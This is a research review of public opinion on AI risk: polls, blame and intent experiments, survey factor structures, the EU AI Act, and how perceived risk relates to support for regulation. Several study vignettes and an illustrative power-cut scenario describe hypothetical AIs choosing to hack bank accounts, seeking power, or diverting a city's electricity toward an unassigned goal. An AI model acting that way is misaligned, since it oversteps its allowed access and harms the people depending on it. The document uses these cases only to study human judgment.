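YouGov's breakdown by ideology covers a longer period. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen 19 points to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Chance variation would account for a change of at most about eight points among liberals, even if each poll had included only 300 of them.

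Politics may explain the rise better than alarming incidents, which would probably have worried at least some conservatives too. Between 2023 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to Donald Trump, a Republican who has opposed slowing down AI development because of competition with China. Liberals may have come to think that a government they distrust is failing to control AI, while conservatives had less reason to change their minds. But incidents could still be the cause, because the two groups follow different news and may not have heard about the same ones.

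The size of the political divide depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it. The gap was much wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. It was about as wide in the Fox News poll, where 52% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats were comfortable with autonomous weapons. That question was about the military during a war with Iran under a Republican president, so people's views of the war and the president may have influenced their answers as much as their views of AI.

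## Does it matter to people whether a harm was intended?

People who compared causes of death for Johnson and Tversky grouped homicide, war and terrorism together, apart from the other causes. A similar reaction to intent may be one reason more Americans worry about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents harming it. Experiments can isolate the effect of intent by describing the same damage to every participant and changing only whether somebody meant to cause it.

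### Deliberate damage looks bigger

In one experiment from Ames and Fiske's *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that the employees would work harder. The loss was the same in both versions, but people who thought it was deliberate rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

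That isn't necessarily a mistake, since losing pay to a scheming boss may well hurt more than losing it to an incompetent one. This explanation fits less well with another experiment, in which 55 people read about a water shortage, saw a list of the losses it had caused, such as $600 worth of crops, and estimated the total, which was actually $2,862. People who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose gave an average estimate of $5,120, or 79% too high, while the others averaged $2,753.

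Accounts differ on what the others had read. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a natural drought. If it was a drought, the experiment compared harm someone caused with harm no one caused, and some of the effect could come from having somebody to blame rather than from intent.

The overestimate persisted when people had a financial incentive to be accurate, and when they could express their anger by entering punitive damages separately. Ames and Fiske concluded that people who want to blame someone exaggerate the damage to build a case. In their data, the wish to blame statistically accounted for the whole effect.

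Legal training doesn't seem to remove this bias. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a comparison group all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental harms of a similar range. Intent explained about half the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.51). The judges and attorneys rated accidents as less harmful than the comparison group did, but rated intentional harms about the same.

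Intent has an even larger effect on blame. In a scenario from *Moral contamination*, someone knocked a child to the ground and broke the child's arm. The average blame rating was 6.6 if the act was intentional and 0.9 if it was not, a gap of about five standard deviations. *When empathy leads to aggression* found a similar pattern for punishment, with an average severity rating of 54.5 for intentional harm to a person and 21.4 for accidental harm. Participants even wanted harsher punishment for intentional harm to an object (37.1) than for accidental harm to a person.

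People blame someone who causes an accident if that person should have prevented it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) applies the path model of blame to harm from generative AI. In this model, blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to.

### Terrorism compared with accidents

Blame concerns what has already happened, while fear is mostly about what could happen next. The best evidence on how intent affects fear comes from *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*, by William Burns and Paul Slovic. They randomly assigned students in San Diego County to different versions of a disaster at a local theme park. The 16 scenarios varied the cause, the victims and the number of casualties (0, 15 or 495). The students then answered questions about their perceptions and how they would behave.

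The most influential features were whether the incident was terrorism and whether it involved an explosion or an infectious disease. The number of casualties made little difference once the other features were taken into account. But terrorism differs from an accident in more than intent. Some non-terrorist scenarios described deliberate crimes and others unintended events, and motive mattered less than whether the incident was terrorism. An ordinary criminal who uses AI might therefore cause less alarm than a terrorist who does the same damage.

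In *The Diffusion of Fear*, Burns and Slovic (2008) used the survey results in a computer simulation of a city with a million adults. They simulated three incidents that each killed 500 people. The first two rows of the table are assumptions in the model, and the last row is its output.

| | Anthrax attack | Bomb | Accidental propane explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the danger signal, from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
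| Length of the investigation | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Adults still fearful after two months | 44% | 24% | 20% |

Burns and Slovic built a stronger danger signal for terrorism than for accidents into their simulation, based on their survey and conversations with emergency workers, so the results can't show that people fear terrorism more. They do show how fear might spread and fade if the assumptions are right. Fear rose much higher after the bomb and anthrax attacks than after the accidental explosion, but two months later it was only four points higher for the bomb than for the accident, and 20 points lower for the bomb than for the anthrax. Burns and Slovic attribute the slower recovery from anthrax largely to the longer investigation. By the same logic, an AI failure that nobody could explain for months might frighten people for longer than an attack that police solved in a week.

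The fear of terrorism may also come from probability neglect, in which people focus on how terrible another attack would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) attributes this to the vivid images that follow an attack. Accidents can produce vivid images too, so probability neglect can occur whether or not a harm was intended.

### Do people judge machines by the same rules?

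In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) tested whether people react differently when a machine does what a human might have done. They recruited 5,904 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and randomly gave them scenarios about either a human or a machine. Usually 150 to 200 people judged each version.

In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the risky choice failed, people thought the algorithm's decision was more harmful and more morally wrong than the politician's, although they considered the two equally intentional. When the choice was to save half the town, people judged the two about equally. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people gave the politician credit for trying to do the right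 thing, but saw the algorithm as a defective system.

The result was similar for car accidents. When a vehicle swerved to avoid a falling tree and seriously injured a pedestrian, people judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver and thought the car had acted slightly more intentionally. But people tended to judge human managers and recruiters who discriminated against applicants more harshly than algorithms that did the same, and they saw the humans' actions as more intentional.

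Hidalgo and colleagues summarised their findings in the rule that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". They estimated it with this equation, leaving out terms for differences between individuals:

W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

How wrong, harmful and intentional an act seems are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of intent on wrongness changes linearly with the amount of harm. For an act with the highest possible harm, going from no intent to full intent raised wrongness by 0.35 to 0.40 if a human did it, but only by 0.14 to 0.20 if a machine did, depending on the version of the model. Intent therefore mattered for machines too, but less than half as much.

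Unlike the comparison of human and machine versions, these figures don't show cause and effect. People rated harm and intent after learning who had acted, so their ratings could depend on whether it was a human or a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues call their modelling assumption "heroic" for this reason. Most of the scenarios also involve mishaps, unfairness or offence rather than attacks, so they are a weak guide to how people would judge an AI that set out to hurt someone.

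### When do people see intent in an AI?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) came closer to comparing misuse with an AI acting on its own. About 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts and causes financial losses. The stories differed only in which decisions the user made and which the AI made. Participants rated both the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

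| What happened | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and hacked to get money for it | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

Most of the blame shifted from the user to the AI when the AI chose the harmful method. Participants blamed the AI about equally whether it was pursuing its user's goal or seeking power for itself, though engineers might see a big difference between the two. In both stories, participants also thought the AI was better able than the user to foresee the outcome (about 69 compared with about 42).

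In an earlier experiment with the second story, 26% of participants' written explanations referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a norm. People seem to attribute intent to an AI when it chooses a harmful act on its own, even if they don't think it hates anybody. They may do so even when the harm was an accident and the user acted in good faith.

When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human hacked the accounts, participants consistently thought the human played the larger causal role, so they were not simply using the AI as a scapegoat. Even in the case of plain misuse, they gave the AI that followed the instructions a blame rating of 47, presumably far more than most people would give an ordinary tool used in a crime.

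Describing a machine as more able to plan and act can also lead people to judge it more as they judge humans. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, analysed answers from 625 people in Britain. Each judged nine acts by "Alice", whom the researchers described either as a human or as one of four kinds of machine. The machines differed in agency, the ability to plan and act, and in experience, the ability to feel things such as pain or fear. When a machine had more agency, people gave more weight to intent and less to harm. Describing a machine as able to feel did not have this effect.

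If so, greater agency should make people condemn a machine more for deliberate harm, but perhaps forgive its accidents more readily. It may also lead them to blame humans less. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable.

None of these experiments measured whether a human-like AI is more frightening. Zhang and colleagues mention a theory of stereotypes under which people would fear an AI that seems competent but cold, with killer robots as their example. On that theory, a machine that seemed able to plan but not to care would be scarier than one that also seemed to have human feelings, so making an AI more human-like could increase or reduce fear.

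### Whom do people blame when AI does harm?

People often blame several parties for an AI's actions. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, on how people blame AI systems, their developers and their users for harmful decisions. Participants blamed developers and users heavily. Unfairness mainly increased blame for developers, while greater harm mainly increased blame for users. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI.

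How much participants blamed the AI depended on whether they thought a machine could deserve blame. Those who thought it could blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the humans, and those who thought the idea made no sense did not blame it. An average blame rating for an AI may therefore combine two groups with opposite views and describe neither well.

This seems to conflict with Hidalgo and colleagues' finding that people judge machines mainly by the harm they do. But their participants rated how wrong an action was, and a person can think a driverless car did something very wrong without blaming the car. The conflict with Carro and Lagnado is harder to resolve. Lima and colleagues tried to test whether people blame an AI more when they see it as more autonomous, but their descriptions didn't change how autonomous people thought it was. Carro and Lagnado's stories made clear who had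 decided what, which may explain why autonomy made such a difference in their study.

Companies can also be held more responsible when they use AI. In Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios, when an advertisement caused outrage, people put more of the responsibility on the company if an AI had designed it than if a human marketer had. Carro and Lagnado found that adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the causal role people gave to the user, but not to the AI. An autonomous product may not shield its developer from blame.

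### One power cut with three causes

Suppose that in each of three cases, a city loses power for two days, at a cost of $10 million. In the first, an extortionist orders an AI agent to break into the grid's controls. In the second, the grid's own AI software misreads a sensor and disconnects the city. In the third, the AI running the grid diverts the city's electricity to the computers it runs on, because more computing power would help it reach a goal nobody gave it.

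The table applies the evidence on intent, terrorism and blame to the three versions.

| | Criminal using AI | Software fault | AI with its own goal | Tested for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived damage | Too high | About right | Too high, if people see intent | No |
| Fear | High, especially if it looks like terrorism | Lower, unless the fault stays unexplained | Probably high | No |
| Blame | Mostly the criminal, partly the AI | The developer and the grid company | Mostly the AI, but also its developer | Partly |
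| Preferred remedy | Punishment and tighter security | Better testing, or human operators | Limits on what AI may do alone | No |

If people misjudged this damage as badly as they misjudged the water shortage, they would estimate the cost at about $18 million if they blamed a criminal and just under $10 million if they blamed a fault. This is only an illustration, because people adding up small losses on a screen may behave differently from people who have spent two nights in the dark.

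The prediction about blame has the most support. The stories about bank theft closely resemble the first and third versions, although a theft harms fewer people than a power cut and doesn't shut down hospitals. They have no equivalent of the second version, in which the AI malfunctions. For that version, the closest evidence is the accident scenarios from Hidalgo and colleagues, where people were harsher on machines than on humans.

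Fear is much harder to predict for the AI with its own goal. Like an attacker, it might do the same again. It is also new and poorly understood, and those qualities made imaginary accidents seem more alarming in Slovic's earlier research. Yet people may find it less believable than a criminal. They might also see it as a broken machine that engineers can repair, and so fear it no more than the software fault. Equal blame for the power-seeking AI and the one that merely chose a bad method doesn't imply equal fear, because people could still expect only one of them to try again.

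Which remedies people would want is mostly guesswork. A court can't imprison a program as it could an extortionist, so people who blame an AI may want to switch it off, restrict it or punish the company behind it. Hidalgo and colleagues' participants often wanted to replace an AI with a human after it caused offence, which suggests that some would want human operators back in charge of the grid. People rarely mention a failed power grid when they describe AI's dangers in their own words, so many would be choosing a remedy for a problem they had never considered. A direct test would describe each version of the power cut to a different random group, then ask everyone how afraid they were, whom they blamed and which rules they wanted.

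## Do people tell AI dangers apart, or hold one general worry?

The power-cut example rests on the assumption that people would see a different danger in each of its three versions, but they might react to all three with much the same unease about AI. People may have separate opinions about misuse, accidents and loss of control, or they may have one general attitude to AI, positive or negative, that influences all their answers. If most people have one general attitude, those who fear an AI takeover will largely be the same people who fear AI scams, and it will be hard to tell from a survey which fear lies behind their other opinions.

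### What each possibility predicts

Telling AI dangers apart can mean that people find some dangers more worrying than others, which average ratings show, or that different people worry about different dangers, which correlations between ratings show. Suppose Ann rates her worry about AI scams at 4 out of 4 and her worry about an AI takeover at 2, while Ben gives 3 and 1, and Cara gives 2 and 0. All three distinguish the dangers, since each worries two points more about scams. Yet the correlation between the two ratings is 1, because whoever worries more about one danger also worries more about the other.

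A hypothetical survey can illustrate the correlations. It asks two questions about misuse (scams and deepfakes) and two about loss of control (an AI that resists being switched off and an AI that takes over). The table gives invented results for three cases. The last two columns show the share of variation in answers that a factor analysis would attribute to its two strongest factors.

| Invented example | Correlation between questions on the same danger | Correlation between questions on different dangers | First factor | Second factor |
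|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate worries | 0.6 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| One general worry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 70% | 10% |
| A mixture | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 20% |

If people's worries about AI are separate, how much someone fears scams doesn't predict how much she fears a takeover. If people hold one general worry, fear of scams predicts fear of a takeover as well as fear of deepfakes does. A mixture of general and separate worries is harder to recognise, because its first factor is nearly as large as the one a single worry would produce. Finding one big factor therefore doesn't prove that people hold only one worry.

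Acquiescence complicates all this, as does a preference for the high end of any scale, because both make answers to unrelated questions correlate.

### Scales with several kinds of fear

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) was an early attempt to measure separate fears about AI. It surveyed 891 members of a German online panel in autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Of these, 82% had the highest school-leaving certificate. Each participant was randomly assigned to think about AI in medical treatment, lending or hiring, then rated how threatening they found four things AI can do, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating for one typical question on each of the four.

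| How threatening is AI that … | Medical treatment | Lending | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| detects something, such as a disease | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| forecasts how it will develop | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| recommends what to do | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| decides what to do | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

These people's average ratings differed sharply between uses of AI. They hardly minded an AI that detects diseases, but one that decides on the treatment seemed almost as threatening to them as one that decides on loans. In all three areas, the average threat rating was at least a point higher when the AI made the decision than when it only made a recommendation.

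A factor analysis supported four separate factors, one for each thing AI can do, but Kieslich and colleagues describe them as highly correlated. Their test for whether factors are distinct is also fairly lenient, since on the published figures two factors could correlate at 0.75 and still pass. All four factors predicted people's fear about equally well, so distinguishing them did not help explain who was afraid. An earlier version of the scale separated perceiving something from identifying it, but the 304 people who tried it could not tell the two apart, so the researchers merged them.

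The four factors are functions of AI rather than the kinds of danger this report covers. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, come closer to measuring those dangers. Between July and October 2024, they surveyed 1,151 adults for a study at Sakarya University in Türkiye, using mailing lists, social media and paper questionnaires. Participants agreed or disagreed with 63 statements from existing scales, and their answers formed nine factors that together explained 64% of the variation.

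One factor, "technoparanoia", covers surveillance and misuse ("AI is being secretly used to monitor society"). Another, "cybernetic revolt", covers loss of control ("AI may one day act against human control"). Others include losing jobs to AI, discomfort dealing with AI directly, and general anxiety about it. Two of the nine factors, confidence in using technology and willingness to learn about AI, are not anxieties.

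Correlations between the factors ranged from about 0.15 to 0.61. Fear of a revolt correlated at 0.42 with fear of losing jobs, and technoparanoia at 0.46 with general anxiety. A correlation of 0.42 means that one fear accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other (0.42 squared), so these people's worries were partly separate.

It is much less certain that people had exactly nine kinds of worry. The researchers began with blocks of similar statements, which tend to form factors. The published reliability of the three statements about a revolt implies that they correlated with one another at about 0.88, so they were close to being the same question asked three times. One of the statistical checks is also based on 190 pairs of questions, the number for a 20-item questionnaire, when 63 items would make 1,953 pairs. The exact figures therefore need some caution.

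People who were more anxious about AI were also more eager to learn about it (0.61), the strongest correlation in the study. Those who suspected secret surveillance were also more confident with technology (0.46). Perhaps people who follow AI closely become both worried and curious. The same pattern would appear if some participants agreed with whatever they read, which would also make the fears look more closely related than they are.

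Researchers often combine such answers into a single score. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports norms from 3,270 adults whose mix of ages, sexes and regions closely matched the population. The average was 73.6 for women and 65.5 for men, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The total is a reasonable summary if the fears rise and fall together, but two people with the same score could still fear different things.

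### One worry behind sixteen

The clearest evidence for a general worry comes from a study by Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research and tools on reasoning. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that 403 US adults rated 16 possible concerns about AI in October 2025, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The concerns included scams, lost jobs and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything.

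All 16 concerns correlated positively with one another, at 0.48 on average, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. These findings are nearly the same evidence, though the report presents them as separate. If every pair of concerns correlated at exactly 0.48, the first factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%, of the variation.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports another American survey, in which eight concerns about AI formed a scale with a reliability of 0.87. This implies a similar average correlation, about 0.46. Both American figures are higher than most of those from Türkiye, perhaps because the questions all had the same form ("how concerned are you about …?"), which led people to give similar answers.

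The general factor explained half of the variation in the Clearer Thinking study. The other half is a mix of worries about particular dangers and careless answers, and measuring how much each contributes would require asking the same people again. Some of it must reflect worries about particular dangers, because political views were related to only two of the 16 concerns. Conservatives were slightly less worried about AI increasing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). If people had only a general worry, politics should have been related to all 16 concerns or to none.

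Participants ranked misinformation, scams and authoritarian control highest, all of which involve people using AI to deceive or oppress others. Superintelligence was thirteenth, and the possibility that AI itself might suffer came last by a wide margin. Every other concern averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

Half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence, for example, included the warning that it could mean "the end of all life on earth". Participants who read the longer descriptions were only 0.14 points more concerned on average, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that people didn't base their opinion of each danger mainly on the details they read. A settled attitude to AI would explain this, but so would prior knowledge, since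 most participants said they already knew at least a moderate amount about AI.

### Worried about AI, or worried in general?

A general worry about AI could be part of something broader. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used answers from 5,255 US adults in a Pew Research Center survey that asked about both AI and road safety. They applied latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, to nine questions about the risks of AI and found four groups, which they named Extreme Alarm (29%), Concerned Pragmatists (43%), Moderate Skeptics (18%) and AI Ambivalent (11%).

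The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local problems unrelated to AI, such as speeding, drunk driving and drivers using their phones. The exception was a question comparing AI with human drivers, where answers depended on trust in AI rather than concern about it.

Rafe and colleagues see this as support for Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's theory that people's fears reflect their view of society. A simpler possibility is that some people are anxious about most things. An even simpler one is that some tend to choose the answer that sounds more serious. In all three cases, part of what surveys record as fear of AI is not specific to AI. Researchers could check for this by asking about a few unrelated hazards and measuring how strongly AI fears still correlate with each other after controlling for those answers.

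### Forty-eight AI systems and three legal tiers

Laws often depend on telling risks apart. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into three tiers and treats each differently. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the public would sort AI systems the same way.

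| Tier | What the Act does | Examples from the study | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Bans the system | Judging from people's personality whether they will commit a crime; inferring students' emotions in class | 10 |
| High risk | Sets binding requirements, such as accurate data, record-keeping and human oversight | Grading exams; deciding who gets promoted | 26 |
| Minimal risk | Encourages developers to follow such requirements voluntarily | Summarising books; helping programmers write code | 12 |

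The study recruited 1,421 people through online panels in Germany, Spain, France and the United States, and analysed 1,413 of them. Each participant saw four of the 48 systems, chosen at random, so about 118 people judged each system. They were not told which tier a system belonged to. They rated from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk) how much risk each system posed to 13 things the Act aims to protect, such as health, equal treatment and democracy. Then they chose whether the system should be banned, "regulated in some way" or left unregulated.

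People saw moderate risk in systems from every tier of the Act. Lima and colleagues estimate that ratings in line with the Act would have been about 6 for banned systems, 3 to 5 for high-risk systems and 0 to 2 for minimal-risk systems. The largest gap between tiers was 0.67 points, a little over half a standard deviation, between banned and minimal-risk systems on the risk to personal liberty. With a gap that size, if one person rated a banned system and another a minimal-risk one, the banned system would get the higher rating only about two times in three. Ratings of banned and high-risk systems did not clearly differ on ten of the 13 items.

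People's views on regulation were just as uniform. Most wanted every kind of system regulated but not banned. Only about one person in four wanted a ban even for the two systems that met the most opposition, both of which the Act bans. Participants rated the Act's requirements as similarly important for all three tiers, between about 4 and 4.6 on a scale up to 6. Views hardly differed across the four countries, although the United States has no equivalent of the Act.

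### Can't tell, or want rules for everything?

Lima and colleagues offer two readings of these results. The first is that people know AI can be risky but cannot tell which systems are riskier. A program that summarises books seems much less of a threat to anyone's liberty than one that helps the police predict crimes, so people who understood both should have rated them very differently. On this reading, the public needs to learn more about AI before its ratings can guide a law.

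The second reading is that people want minimum rules for all AI, which is a coherent opinion. Most people expect every restaurant to meet hygiene rules, even those whose food carries little risk. The EU's data protection law similarly covers all processing of personal data and sets stricter requirements where the risk is greater. There is also some earlier evidence that people prefer this approach. When the European Commission consulted the public in 2020, 55% of businesses but only 39% of citizens agreed with limiting binding requirements to high-risk AI. However, the 406 citizens who answered were volunteers and probably keener on regulation than most.

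The wish for minimum rules explains why people wanted all the systems regulated, but not why they saw similar risks in all of them. A diner can want hygiene rules for every restaurant and still know that oysters are riskier than toast. The similar risk ratings therefore need a separate explanation, and ignorance is only one possible explanation.

The survey's descriptions also named a purpose but left out the harm, because describing the harm might have pushed people towards a ban. For example, the Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The survey mentioned the use of information such as age or disability but not the harm, so participants judged something milder than what the Act forbids. They also had to imagine the missing details, so one person may have pictured a police system that officers use as a hint, and another a system that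 sends people to prison.

The 13 ratings were also hard to make. People in a pilot study misunderstood concepts such as the rule of law, and although the researchers then simplified the wording, some participants may have defaulted to the middle of the scale. "Regulated in some way" was also the middle of three options, and it would suit both people who want a warning label and people who want a licence for every system.

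Other research shows that people can tell uses of AI apart. In the German study from 2019, the same people considered AI that detects diseases harmless but AI that decides on treatments threatening. In the larger German survey by Brauner and colleagues, risk ratings varied widely across the 71 statements. But those statements often named the harm, as in "is misused by criminals", and the 2019 study made the contrast obvious by putting detecting and deciding side by side. People seem to distinguish dangers well when a question points to the danger, but poorly when they have to work it out from a system's purpose.

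That makes the first reading too sweeping, though it still has some merit, since lawmakers and ordinary users usually have to judge a system by its purpose. The second reading fits the answers about regulation better, but a proper test would ask people about specific rules and their costs. Someone who wants book summarisers "regulated in some way" may not want regulation that makes them more expensive.

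### Do experts draw sharper lines?

If the public doesn't clearly tell the dangers apart because people know little about AI, experts should distinguish them better. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, rate the 71 statements, and compared their ratings with those of the 1,100 members of the German public. The scales again run from −100 to +100.

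| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | +78 | +68 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |
| independently drives automobiles | +60 | +69 | −11 | +36 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +79 | +47 | +5 | +21 |

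Experts distinguished between the dangers more sharply than the public did. They were almost certain that criminals would misuse AI but doubted that humans would lose control of it. Their likelihood ratings for the two differed by 115 points, compared with 50 points for the public. Experts saw less risk than the public on average (+19 compared with +35), but they rated criminal misuse as riskier.

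Average risk ratings varied more across the 71 statements among experts than among the public, with standard deviations of 31 and 19 points. Part of the experts' spread is chance, because each of their averages is based on only about 25 ratings and has a margin of error of about 25 points. But removing that noise would lower their standard deviation only to about 29. The answers date from 2024 or earlier, and experts may now be less confident about keeping control of AI because it has advanced so quickly since then.

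The two groups also differed in how perceived risk and benefit contributed to their overall opinion of AI. Brauner and colleagues examined this by averaging each person's ratings and running a regression.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of risk in overall opinion | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Weight of benefit in overall opinion | +0.62 | +0.70 |
| Differences in overall opinion explained | 55% | 82% |
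| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |

Benefit counted for about three times as much as risk among experts and twice as much among the public. The last two rows are more informative about a general attitude. Members of the public who thought AI risky usually also thought it useless and disliked it, as we would expect if a single feeling lay behind all three answers. Experts more often thought AI both risky and useful. But their opinions of AI may have varied less from person to person, which would by itself weaken the correlation between their answers.

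This difference appears only in comparisons between people. When Brauner and colleagues compared statements instead, risk and benefit correlated at −0.53 for experts and −0.52 for the public, and risk had almost the same weight in both groups. Both experts and laypeople tended to see the riskier uses of AI as less useful.

An American study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), covers dangers closer to the kinds this report distinguishes. In it, 400 registered voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences rated how likely each of 18 large-scale risks was and, separately, how much damage it would do. The risks included accidents, terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation.

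Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than the other group did, and the gap in damage ratings was especially large for misuse. But both groups thought existential risks were less likely and more damaging than economic or ethical ones, such as financial instability or lost privacy. If voters were answering from one general fear, they would be unlikely to rate the same risk low on likelihood and high on damage.

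Gruetzemacher and colleagues then looked for clusters of risks whose ratings correlated at more than 0.5. In the ratings of damage, both groups had separate clusters for misuse, catastrophes, threats to information (such as mass disinformation) and geopolitical threats. This is the best evidence that people treat misuse as a separate category. Neither group had a cluster for accidents.

When judging likelihood, voters connected the clusters more than experts did. Voters who expected misuse also tended to expect geopolitical conflict, and those who expected conflict tended to expect catastrophe. Experts mostly treated these risks as independent. Some of the difference may come from counting only correlations above about 0.5, because with so few experts, each of their correlations has a margin of error of about 0.14.

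Voters may have connected the dangers because they hold one general worry, or because they think one danger could lead to another. For example, terrorists could use an AI weapon, governments could blame one another, and a war could follow. Someone who thinks this way can tell the dangers apart and still have good reason to expect them to rise and fall together. Voters were also more likely than experts to want AI development slowed down or paused. They may want this simply because they see more risk, but slowing down is also an obvious choice for people who think one danger leads to another, because it addresses all of them at once.

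## Which fears go with support for which safety measures?

Governments can slow AI development, test systems, license developers or make companies pay for harm. If people matched remedies to dangers, those who fear accidents would mostly want testing, and those who fear a takeover would want a pause. To check this, researchers have to ask the same people which dangers they fear and which measures they support. Few have done so, and most of those measured fear of AI in general rather than fear of particular dangers.

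### General fear and support for bans

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults conducted from May to July 2023. They averaged the answers to several questions to get six scores, each from 1 to 7.

| Score | What the questions covered |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction; robots or AIs may harm me, people in the USA, or future generations |
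| Trust in government | Trust in governments' part in AI; whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules |
| Trust in AI companies | Trust in the companies; whether developers put safety before profit and can control every version of their AI |
| Trust in AI | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI |
| Support for a slowdown (soft regulation) | Public campaigns, and government regulation, to slow AI development |
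| Support for bans (strong regulation) | Bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI |

They then used regression to predict support from the other scores, holding constant age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI.

| | Slowdown | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
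| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, which are about 1.6 points for all the risk and support scores. So if two people are otherwise alike but one rates AI's risk a point higher, we'd expect her support to be about half a point higher for a slowdown and 0.6 points higher for bans. Personal characteristics and exposure to AI explained only 6% to 8% of the differences in support. Adding the trust scores raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46% for both measures.

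Without any controls, perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for a slowdown and at 0.64 with support for bans. Slovic and colleagues found a similar correlation across people, 0.58, between the perceived risk of nuclear power and the wish to reduce it.

The risk score doesn't show which danger people had in mind, since even the question about extinction leaves open how AI would cause it. That question had the lowest average of the four (3.86, just below the midpoint). The risk and policy questions also overlap, since a person who thinks AI is likely to cause extinction is already close to supporting a ban on AI smarter than humans.

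### Whether to have rules, and how strict

A German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), included a question specifically about control. It used telephone interviews in June 2023 with a random sample of 1,506 people aged 14 or over. Its analysis used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link questions whose answers help predict one another.

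Each question in the network has a table giving the probability of each answer, based only on the answers to the questions with arrows leading to it. An arrow runs from fear of uncontrollable AI to people's opinion of the EU's planned AI rules, and another from that opinion to whether they want legal requirements for AI at all. In this network, once we know someone's opinion of the EU rules, knowing their fear doesn't help predict whether they want legal requirements. A computer found the arrows by searching for a diagram that fitted the answers well without being too complicated. It repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and combined the results into the final diagram.

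The middle column below gives the published probabilities. The last column follows from them if fear is related to support only through people's opinion of the EU rules.

| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | EU rules are not strict enough | There should be legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 88% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 89% |
| Somewhat agree | 28% | 90% |
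| Strongly agree | 48% | 91% |

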